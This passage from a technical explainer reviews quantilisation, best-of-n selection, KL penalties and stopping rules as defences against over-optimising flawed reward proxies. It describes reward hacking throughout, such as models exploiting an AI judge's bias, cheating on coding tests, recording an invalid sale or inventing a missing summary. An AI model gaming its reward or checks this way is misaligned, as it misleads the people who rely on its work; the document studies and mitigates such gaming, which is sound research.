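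### Choosing the fraction

If the proxy overstates the true value of ordinary behaviour by *k* on average, counting understatements as zero, the bound implies that the quantiliser's expected true value is at least

expected proxy score − k/q.

A smaller q raises both the first term and the amount subtracted, so a designer who can estimate *k* can look for the q that gives the best guarantee. In the three-output example, *k* is 0.0048 and the guarantee is highest at q = 0.51, which includes outputs 1 and 3 in full. The guaranteed value is 0.61, and the actual value is 0.88.

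The estimate of *k* can be rough, as long as it is not zero. Any figure between 0.0004 and about 0.07 leads to the same choice of q, and a higher one leads to plain imitation. A designer who tested 50 ordinary replies would have a 36 per cent chance of never seeing output 3. She might then estimate *k* at zero, conclude that the proxy never overstates anything, and choose the smallest practical q, which would give her output 3 every time.

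Some proxies don't work well with any value of q. If every high-scoring action is harmful, a small q selects harmful actions and a large q mostly reproduces ordinary behaviour, so the designer needs a better proxy.

### When ordinary behaviour has hidden benefits

Taylor's bound accounts only for hidden costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the proxy may also omit benefits. He divides the true reward for an action into an explicit reward, which is the proxy, and an implicit reward, which nobody wrote down. Human demonstrations of the task serve as the reference distribution. He assumes that the average implicit reward across the demonstrations is at least −k, because a teacher may forget to mention a mistake but shouldn't often make it herself.

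If no action has an implicit reward above some limit *c*, the quantiliser's expected true reward is at least

expected proxy score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q.

The last term is there because the system may stop doing things that had hidden benefits. Suppose half of ordinary actions carry a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. They cancel out, so *k* is zero. If the harmful half happens to score higher on the proxy, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions and loses 10 every time. (Counting the harms alone, as Taylor's version does, gives the same answer, because *k* is then 5.)

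When the limits are different, the quantiliser loses its advantage.

| Limits on the implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits limited, harms unlimited | Quantiliser |
| Harms limited, benefits unlimited | Maximiser or plain imitation |
| Neither limited | Plain imitation |

If no action can do more than a certain amount of hidden harm, a maximiser's true result can fall below its proxy score by at most that amount. Maximising gives the best guarantee if the possible gains in proxy score are large enough; otherwise, imitation does. Carey proves that no strategy in between can guarantee more than the better of these two.

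If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, any departure from the demonstrations is risky. An action the system takes more often than people do may have an enormous hidden harm, and one it takes less often may have an enormous hidden benefit. If the two balance out in the demonstrations, the demonstrations will look harmless on average, but the system's behaviour could be arbitrarily bad.

Carey also warns against a popular alternative, in which a system picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to the demonstrations. Where actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a robot's joint, any exact action has zero probability in the demonstrations, so a system that picks one has no limit on its possible loss, however much weight it gives to imitation.

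Which of these cases is realistic depends on the task. *When to use quantilization*, Carey's shorter post on the same theory, treats both harms and benefits as unlimited for a fully general autonomous system, since its actions could have vast consequences. For narrower tasks, the post sets four conditions:

- doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough
- everything important is in either the proxy or the demonstrations
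- the system does not reduce the frequency of huge unseen benefits
- the proxy offers enough improvement to justify leaving imitation behind

The condition about unseen benefits is probably the hardest to check. Suppose an insurer ranks ways of handling claims by speed. An experienced clerk occasionally spends two days on a suspicious file and uncovers a large fraud. Such slow methods never reach the top tenth, so the quantiliser would stop finding frauds, and the insurer might not notice for years.

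### Three games with misleading scores

Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that he knew to be misleading.

In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley and should reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. The proxy rewarded it at every step for being far to the right, and a learner that maximised this reward stayed on the hill without crossing the finish line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward. The proxy was its average forward lean at the ankle, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely. The true reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball this way.

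The reference behaviour came from recordings of people: 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 380 games of pinball from an existing dataset, and 3,835 attempts at Hopper by Carey and a student volunteer. (His separate figures for the two Hopper players add up to 3,735.) Carey ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them. He reports results for q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each quantiliser.

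The quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than a network that copied all the recordings, but those with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than this network.

The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates the results. Imitation is the more demanding baseline, because a developer who has the recordings can copy them without a proxy. Only one quantiliser, in one task, clearly justified adding a proxy.

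The results also don't match the theory. Quantilisation should have done best in Video Pinball, the only task where the implicit reward had an upper limit, but it did best in Hopper. A shortage of data may be part of the reason. At q = 0.01 the network had about 38 recordings to copy in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not consistently raise the proxy score, so these networks were poor approximations of a quantiliser. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence for or against the theory, though they do better at showing that selecting the top recordings can leave too few to learn from.

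### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

A reward signal can also be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the faulty reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. They prove that without some assumption about where faults occur, no learner can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible learner.

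They therefore assume that only a few states are faulty and that good states are plentiful. For any level δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also assume that the robot can reach any state and stay there. Their quantiliser visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays in it. This is strictly satisficing with a random choice, because it fixes a reward threshold rather than a fraction of states. The method works because good states are so common that many remain even above a high threshold.

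Suppose one state in 1,000 is faulty and δ is 0.97. At least 3 per cent of states then qualify, so at most one in 30 of those is faulty. Even if the faulty ones give no true reward, the average true reward is at least 0.97 × 29/30, or about 0.94. A maximiser in the same conditions can end up with almost no true reward, because the faulty state may be the one with the highest observed reward. Choosing at random helps because faulty states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers, and it would not help if faults were scattered by chance.

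The kind of randomness matters too. Suppose a robot is in a corridor where 100 doors lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen. If it usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally tries one at random, as many learning systems do, it would nearly always end up in the shower. A robot that chooses between the two rooms with equal probability would reach the kitchen half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation in a small grid. One faulty tile appeared to give a reward of 1 but actually gave 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, depending on the version, which gave 0.9 each. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward per step after a million steps, over 100 runs. It includes Q-learning, a standard algorithm that seeks the highest reward. The last column shows the expected reward from choosing with equal probability among the goal tiles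 and the faulty tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilisers did far better than Q-learning in nearly every case. The exception, a result of 0.05, is strange because no tile is worth between 0.1 and 0.9, so both thresholds should admit the same tiles. The rule itself would have given about 0.45, so the fault was presumably in how the agent explored or learned.

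These averages also hide how much each result depends on chance. With four goal tiles, a quantiliser that chooses with equal probability settles on the faulty tile one time in five and then earns nothing. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the failure is. A robot that wastes one day in five in the shower is a nuisance, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in a power station.

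In most tasks an agent can't earn its reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose among policies. Drawing at random from the policies with the highest reward may not help, because hundreds of them may get their reward from the same faulty state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantiliser that chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. They offer it for theoretical purposes only, since the quantiliser would first have to estimate the value of every policy.

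### Many choices in a row

Taylor's bound covers a single choice. Suppose a clerk settles one claim in ten on the most generous terms available, and an insurer sets up a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that ranks settlements by customer satisfaction. The quantiliser settles every claim on those terms. For any one claim, that is ten times as likely as with the clerk. Over six claims, it is a million times as likely, because the clerk would settle all six that way only once in a million times.

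T independent choices can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it would ordinarily be. If the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each choice, it is still at most 1/q times the ordinary total. The danger comes from harms that depend on the combination of choices. An insurer can afford one generous settlement, for example, but may run out of money if it settles every claim generously.

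Taylor illustrates the problem with a stranger case. A trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and in ordinary behaviour the two are equally likely. Another computer records each trade as a one or a zero and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. Even choosing a trade with certainty only doubles its usual probability, so a system limited to doubling could still write a dangerous program. Taylor doesn't claim that a quantiliser would do this, only that a limit on each choice does not rule it out.

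The obvious remedy, quantilising once over complete plans, brings the bound back to 1/q but removes most of the benefit. Suppose a system makes 100 independent choices, and the proxy score of each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Selecting at random from the top tenth of options in every choice raises the total by about 175. Selecting from the top tenth of complete plans raises it by only about 17.5, because high and low scores largely cancel out within each plan. With 10,000 choices, the safer method would achieve a hundredth of the gain from quantilising each choice separately.

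Complete plans are also hard to search. In a changing world, a plan has to specify what to do in every situation that might arise. With ten possible actions in each of 20 situations, there are 10^20 plans, and the system has to predict how well a plan would work before it can rank it. A designer could make the problem easier by training a second model alongside the quantiliser and guarding only against harms that such a model can learn to detect. The system would then be unprotected against harms that no such model can detect, which may be the ones that matter most.

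Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, found a way round the computational problem in 2018. Her method, *quantilal control*, assumes that hidden costs belong to particular states of the world and add up over time. The policy maximises

expected reward − η × R.

R is the largest ratio, across all states, of the time the new policy spends in a state to the time the reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, spends there. Time in the near future counts for more. If ordinary behaviour spends 1 per cent of its time in some state and the new policy spends 5 per cent there, R is at least 5. Visiting a state that ordinary behaviour never reaches would make R infinite, so the new policy avoids such states. The number η is the upper limit on the hidden cost of ordinary behaviour.

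Kosoy proved that if the weight on future time shrinks by a constant factor at each step, some best policy of this kind depends only on the current state. A computer can find one in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilising is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation here. However, like the aspiration algorithm, the method needs a complete model of a finite environment.

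It also protects only against costs that depend on the state. The insurer can deal with its problem by adding the month's total payments to the description of the state. Ordinary behaviour rarely leads to a very high total, so the policy would have to avoid one too. This works because somebody foresaw that the total would matter. In the trading example, the state would have to include the entire record of trades, which would again make the problem too large to solve.

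### The choice of reference distribution

Every version of the guarantee compares the system with ordinary behaviour, so its strength depends on how safe that behaviour is. If one ordinary action in a million causes a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 actions on average. If one ordinary action in 50 does, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 2 on the probability of disaster, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1.

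The designer needs good evidence about very rare events. To be 95 per cent confident that disasters occur less than once in a million actions, she would need about three million ordinary cases without one. A large insurer may have that many records, but few organisations do. A model that imitates people adds a difficulty, because it may be accurate about common actions but quite wrong about how often people do bizarre ones.

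MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers depend strongly on the choice of reference distribution and behave badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If ordinary actions often cause large harms and large benefits that roughly cancel out, a quantiliser may multiply the harms and lose the benefits.

The distribution also has to stay the same, which is a particular problem in organisations. A reader of *When to use quantilization* suggested that the theory supports paying teachers for reaching a pass mark instead of for every extra point, because good teachers, confident of passing, would then not need to teach to the test. Carey replied that quantilisation instead means picking a teacher at random from those above some level of performance. This works if the amount of false performance in the pool is fixed. If the teachers respond to the rule, they may all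 exploit the measure as far as they can, with no guaranteed limit.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems with agents that are part of the world they act on, observes that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before they start manipulating a measure. Old records would not reveal this manipulation, so a quantiliser is a better defence against the extremal variant of Goodhart's law than against the adversarial one.

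### Is a quantiliser just a maximiser with less to say?

Some critics consider quantilisation a failure because it performs about as well as maximising with a limit on output, which researchers had already considered as a way to control an AI and found unsatisfactory. A quantiliser with q = 2^(−n) scores about as well as a maximiser whose plan must fit into *n* bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. A q of one in a thousand corresponds to about 10 bits, and one in a million to about 20.

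Suppose the reference distribution covers all possible strategies and favours those with short descriptions. Any strategy that fits into *n* bits then makes up at least about 2^(−n) of the distribution, so a quantiliser with a q of about that size will do at least as well as that strategy. Conversely, suppose a computer generates a long list of strategies that look like random draws from the reference distribution. A strategy from the top 2^(−n) will probably appear within the first few multiples of 2^n entries, and the maximiser can identify it by its number in the list, which takes only slightly more than *n* bits.

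This is a good objection to a reference distribution that favours short descriptions, since "build a maximiser" is a short instruction. But like Turner and Tadepalli's results on power-seeking, the objection depends heavily on what the system draws from. The first half of the argument fails when the distribution consists of what experienced clerks do, because a clerk is far less likely to build a maximiser than the shortness of the instruction would suggest.

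The equivalence also concerns only the proxy score, while Taylor's bound applies to the hidden cost. Two systems with the same score can have very different hidden costs. In the second half of the argument, the maximiser can only choose from a list of ordinary strategies. If those strategies are safe enough, its choice will probably be safe too, but because of the list and not because its message is short.

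### Quantilisers and language models

A language model looks like a convenient place to try quantilisation. The model before any training on rewards can provide the reference distribution, and a reward model can rank the replies. A developer could draw 100 replies and send the user one of the ten best, chosen at random. Because the system ranks complete replies, each reply counts as a single choice. Quantilising every word separately would multiply the bound once per word, or hundreds of times in a reply of that length.

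No one appears to have published a test of a quantiliser on a current language model. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The closest experiments use best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the number of draws after which true reward begins to fall in small language models, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of replies whose reward estimates are uncertain.

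A suitable reference distribution may be hard to find. A model trained only to predict text has learned from text by fraudsters and malware authors as well as careful professionals. A commercial chatbot is better behaved, but its developers have usually already trained it on rewards, so its ordinary replies may contain the errors that a quantiliser is supposed to limit.

Many language models now work as agents that write code, run it and react to the result. If an agent quantilises each step separately, even a mild q of 0.5 can make a sequence of 20 steps about a million times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Quantilising the whole task at once would avoid this, but the developer would have to run the task many times in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and choose among the finished attempts. This is possible for a programming task but not for a negotiation with a real customer.

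## Limiting how far search and training go

Best-of-*n* always keeps the highest-scoring of the *n* replies drawn, without the random final choice that a quantiliser makes. The only slack in best-of-*n* comes from the size of *n*, which the designer sets directly.

In the three-output example, best-of-n gives output 3 if any of the draws is output 3, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It gives output 2 only if every draw is output 2, which happens with probability 0.49ⁿ. In all other cases it gives output 1.

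| Draws (n) | Share of output 3 | Average proxy score | Average true value | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.587 | 0.808 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 | 1.40 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.633 | 0.582 | 2.93 |

The system does best with four draws. The first few draws mostly eliminate output 2, and later ones mostly find output 3. With 19 or more draws, the system does worse than if it had sent its first reply, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

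The last column comes from a formula for how far best-of-n can move a model from its ordinary behaviour:

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive it, we give each reply a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of ordinary replies that score lower. Ordinary replies are spread evenly over these ranks, while the best of *n* draws has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density among the winners, and since log u averages −1/n among them, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact if no two replies tie and no single reply is likely. Otherwise it is an upper limit, and in the example the actual divergence at four draws is 0.47. Because the formula grows with log n, 1,000 draws give only about 5.9.

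Best-of-*n* also never makes a reply more than *n* times as likely as it ordinarily is, because each draw has only the ordinary chance of producing it. A quantiliser with q = 1/*n* has the same cap, so Taylor's bound on hidden costs applies to both. Under that cap, the quantiliser gets the higher average proxy score, as her theorem implies. With q = 0.25 it averages 0.622, against 0.613 for best-of-4. In this example its true value is also higher, at 0.86.

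### Measuring the rise and fall

Most later work builds on the measurements Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every level of optimisation pressure, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

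In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and the initial model's gold score counts as zero, two formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

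The formulas also show how much a mistake in *n* or in training time would reduce the gain. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about seven times. But both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a designer who overshoots the best divergence by 50 per cent gives up about 5 per cent of the gain with best-of-n and 2 per cent with reinforcement learning.

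With larger proxy reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with proxy size to make the peak predictable. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A better proxy can therefore be optimised further before it fails. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

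Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may be quite wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward during training. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

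Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, the benefit of pausing to collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model. If developers divide training into *k* equal rounds and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. This gain comes entirely from reducing the loss that β describes. They attribute that loss mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because well-behaved noise alone could not make the gold score fall.

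The second formula also fits results from methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in predicting how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies. But a model judged the replies in both studies, so neither can detect errors that the judge and the proxy share, or cases where people approve of a reply that does not serve them well.

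### Tuning the strength of selection

Anyone with some true scores can look for the peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In the first case, the designer should select as hard as she can. In the second, she should stop at the peak, which the paper calls the *hacking threshold*. In the last, she should not select at all.

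The paper's central theorem is too broad. It states that no other shape is possible for best-of-n and similar methods, for any bounded true reward. Suppose the example had a fourth output that appeared once in 10,000 replies, with the highest proxy score and a true value of 1. The average true value would peak at four draws, sink to about 0.42 near 250 draws and climb above 0.99 by 50,000. The curve does have a single peak if the true value rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls, as it does with the original three outputs.

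The designer can also keep a large *n* and weaken the choice among the draws. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of the *n* replies at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(λ × proxy score).

At λ = 0 all the drawn replies are equally likely to be chosen, and a very large λ amounts to ordinary best-of-n. In the three-output example with 50 draws, soft best-of-n with λ = 30 delivers about 0.86, compared with 0.58 for ordinary best-of-n. Any λ from 20 to 60 gives at least 0.84.

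The best λ is the one at which the covariance between proxy rank and true reward is zero among the replies the system now gives. A designer can use this rule to decide both whether to start optimising and when to stop, whereas Marklund and colleagues' covariance rule covers only whether to start. However, she has to keep checking the true reward as the optimisation pressure rises.

A third method, *Best-of-Poisson*, draws a random number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The designer sets the average number of candidates, which need not be a whole number, so she can finely adjust how strongly the method selects for high proxy scores. If proxy scores are evenly spread, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the smallest possible for any policy with the same average proxy score.

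The researchers use an algorithm called HedgeTune to tune any of these methods. It takes a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the setting at which the true reward stops rising. The true scores can come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use, since the designer needs them only once. But the sample has to contain the rare replies on which the proxy fails, as it does when choosing q for a quantiliser.

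The researchers first tested the approach on 60,000 replies to a single prompt, using a proxy they had made misleading at high scores. Even when only the top 5 per cent of scores were wrong, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 draws onwards. They then trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a larger one. Tuning found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. If the proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

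### When to stop training

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so the designer has to decide how long to train it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from the geometry of the problem.

In a task with finitely many states and actions, one can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with more weight on the near future. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true goal are two directions with some angle between them.

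Training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, that is the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between its direction and the proxy's is less than 90 degrees. Once the point reaches a face, it can only slide along it, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose that on a flat map the proxy increases fastest due east and the true reward increases fastest 60 degrees north of east. Each kilometre east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. Training then reaches a wall running from north-west to south-east and turns south-east along it. Each kilometre now adds 0.71 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. If the true reward increased fastest 30 degrees north of east instead, each kilometre along the wall would add 0.26 to it.

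The designer doesn't know where the true goal lies, but to use the rule she must know that it is within some angle θ of the proxy. She should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain per unit when she moves straight in the proxy's direction. On the map, this happens when θ plus the angle of the turn exceeds 90 degrees. The turn at the wall is 45 degrees, so she should stop there if θ is 60 degrees and carry on if it is 30.

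This protects her against the worst case, which may not be the actual one. If the true goal had pointed 60 degrees *south* of east, each kilometre along the wall would have added 0.97 to the true reward, and she would have lost all of that gain by stopping.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial tasks, such as crossing a grid, with 30,400 combinations of task, settings and proxy. Ordinary training produced Goodhart failure in 19.3 per cent of them. That figure depends on the mix of proxies, which ranged from close copies of the true reward to rewards drawn independently of it. The rule prevented all of these failures, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task.

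In four cases in five there is no decline to prevent, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that training with the rule can earn less true reward than training without it. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The loss was smaller when θ was small, so a designer with a good proxy gives up less reward. But if she underestimates θ, the decline can be as bad as without the rule. Estimating θ takes some access to the true reward, such as expert ratings, and for a large model even the frequencies of its actions are hard to measure.

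### Errors on improbable outputs

In best-of-n, output 3 wins if it turns up once. Reinforcement learning responds differently to rare outputs. Language models usually learn by *policy gradient* methods, which make outputs more likely if they score above the current average and less likely if they score below it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified version with a single prompt. If training on one output has no direct effect on the others, the push on each output is

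its probability × (its proxy score − the average proxy score).

At the start of the three-output example, the average proxy score is 0.552. The push on output 1 is 0.49 × 0.068, or about 0.033, and the push on output 3 is 0.02 × 0.088, or about 0.0018. Output 1 gets about nineteen times as much push as output 3, despite its lower score.

Shang and colleagues prove that if a proxy is wrong only about sufficiently improbable outputs, training on it gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward. They call such errors benign. The proof covers training that takes every possible output into account, so the errors are not benign merely because training steps rarely sample those outputs.

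However, the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. In the simplest version of the model, each unit of training time divides the permitted initial probability by about 22,000. Suppose the proxy were right about outputs 1 and 2 but overstated output 3 by 0.24, and the designer would accept a shift of 10 percentage points in the model's behaviour. The guarantee would no longer hold after about 0.4 units of training time. Even if output 3 initially appeared only once in a trillion replies, the guarantee would fail before three units.

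The actual protection lasts far longer, but it also ends. If training follows the formula exactly, output 1 makes up about 97 per cent of replies after 200 units. Output 3 at first falls from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, but it has the highest score, so its share eventually grows, and it takes over after roughly 30,000 units. For most of that time the true value is close to 0.9 and the proxy score barely moves, so anyone watching would think that training had finished.

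In another theorem, Shang and colleagues show that training can stay near a common, fairly good output for an arbitrarily long time before it reaches a rare, better one. They treat this delay as a problem because the rare output really is the best in their setting. But when the rare output's high score is an error, the delay gives developers time to stop training before it reaches that output.

Real training differs from this model in ways that have opposite effects. It works from samples, so a rare output may never appear. But it also covers many prompts at once, and a trick learned on one prompt can spread to the others.

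Experiments with language models suggest that a model takes longer to start exploiting a flawed measure when the behaviour it rewards is rare, but that the delay is hard to predict. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on scores from an AI judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise in replies. They tried four biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight settings the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the favoured behaviour was already correlated with good answers, because training then reinforced both. In the other two settings it never started, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the favoured behaviour was too rare there and that the model might have needed much more training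 to discover it.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) used a flawed reward for a coding task, and only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to exploit it. In other runs, models that almost never cheated at first learned to do so within 100 steps, and two of them eventually cheated in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest set of runs, with 325 on programming problems. It defines the onset of cheating as the first step at which cheating appears in at least half of all attempts. A model that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Onset also depended on the rest of the training recipe, and came earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem or worked through the problems from easy to hard. A developer therefore can't tell how long it is safe to train just from how rare an exploit is at the start.

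### Does more training bring more gaming?

These experiments all involved a flaw the researchers knew about. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) instead examines how finished models behave in new situations, using eight tests in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one test, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and an automatic check accepts an invented summary.

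Researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first that had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase across the pairs was 301 per cent in the coding tests and 43 per cent in the others. The models had trained largely on mathematics and code, so the gaming grew most in tests that resembled the training.

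Some of the increase probably reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the harder tests to have a chance to cheat. The comparison also has only two data points per pair, so it shows that a full course of this training increases gaming, but not whether half as much training would have avoided most of the problem.

Letting a trained model think for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed the tests more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model gamed at least one test less at high effort. The two Claude models gamed the tests at least as much with no reasoning as with a lot of it. These models date from 2025, but the result suggests that capping thinking time would be a poor substitute for limiting training. Telling a model not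 to exploit the test, or letting it give up on an impossible task, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

Longer training does not always make things worse. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers doubled training on a set of easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the rate of cheating hardly changed. They conclude that training had converged. This is the most likely explanation, but another 400 steps could not rule out a later change like the one in the three-output example, where training also looks converged for a very long time before output 3 takes over.

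Earlier work on simulated tasks gives more reason to doubt that a steady trend will continue. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxies. With five of the proxies, more capable agents earned less true reward, and with four of those five the fall was sudden.

In one of these tasks, a self-driving car has to join a motorway. The true goal included short journeys for everyone, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, models stopped the car on the slip road instead. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic flowed freely, but the stopped car's passengers made no progress. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

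The sudden falls came as models grew larger, not as training went on, so they are mainly a warning against finding a safe stopping point on a small model and applying it to a larger one. Gao and colleagues found that the peak hardly moved with model size, which is some reassurance, but they compared only two sizes. The kind of error may also matter, because a learned reward model's errors are probably spread over many replies, whereas the motorway proxy had a single large loophole that a model either found or missed.

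Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when cheating would take over in a model with 4 billion. Across eight training recipes that the simulator had not seen, its estimate of the typical onset was off by 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five real runs of each recipe. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that let training run almost twice as long before cheating became dominant.

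This partly answers Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But the simulator has to be trained on runs where cheating occurred, and the researchers had a detector for each kind of cheating. The simulator cannot predict an exploit that appears in none of those runs.

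## Keeping a system close to reference behaviour

A developer who can't tell when to stop training can make every departure from ordinary behaviour costly from the start. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the proxy score, so that the policy maximises

average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

For a language model, the reference policy is normally the model as it was before training on rewards. β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from that policy, and 1/β is the optimisation pressure λ in Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law.

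### The best policy under a penalty

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Write p(y) for the reference probability of output y, r(y) for its proxy score and π(y) for its probability under the new policy. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the objective. The quantity

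r(y) − β × log(π(y)/p(y))

must therefore be the same for every output, and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Raising an output's score by β multiplies its probability by about 2.7 relative to the other outputs. In the three-output example, output 3's lead of 0.02 over output 1 roughly doubles its odds relative to output 1 at β = 0.03, but multiplies them by 55 at β = 0.005.

| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average true value | KL divergence |
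|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 | 2.30 |

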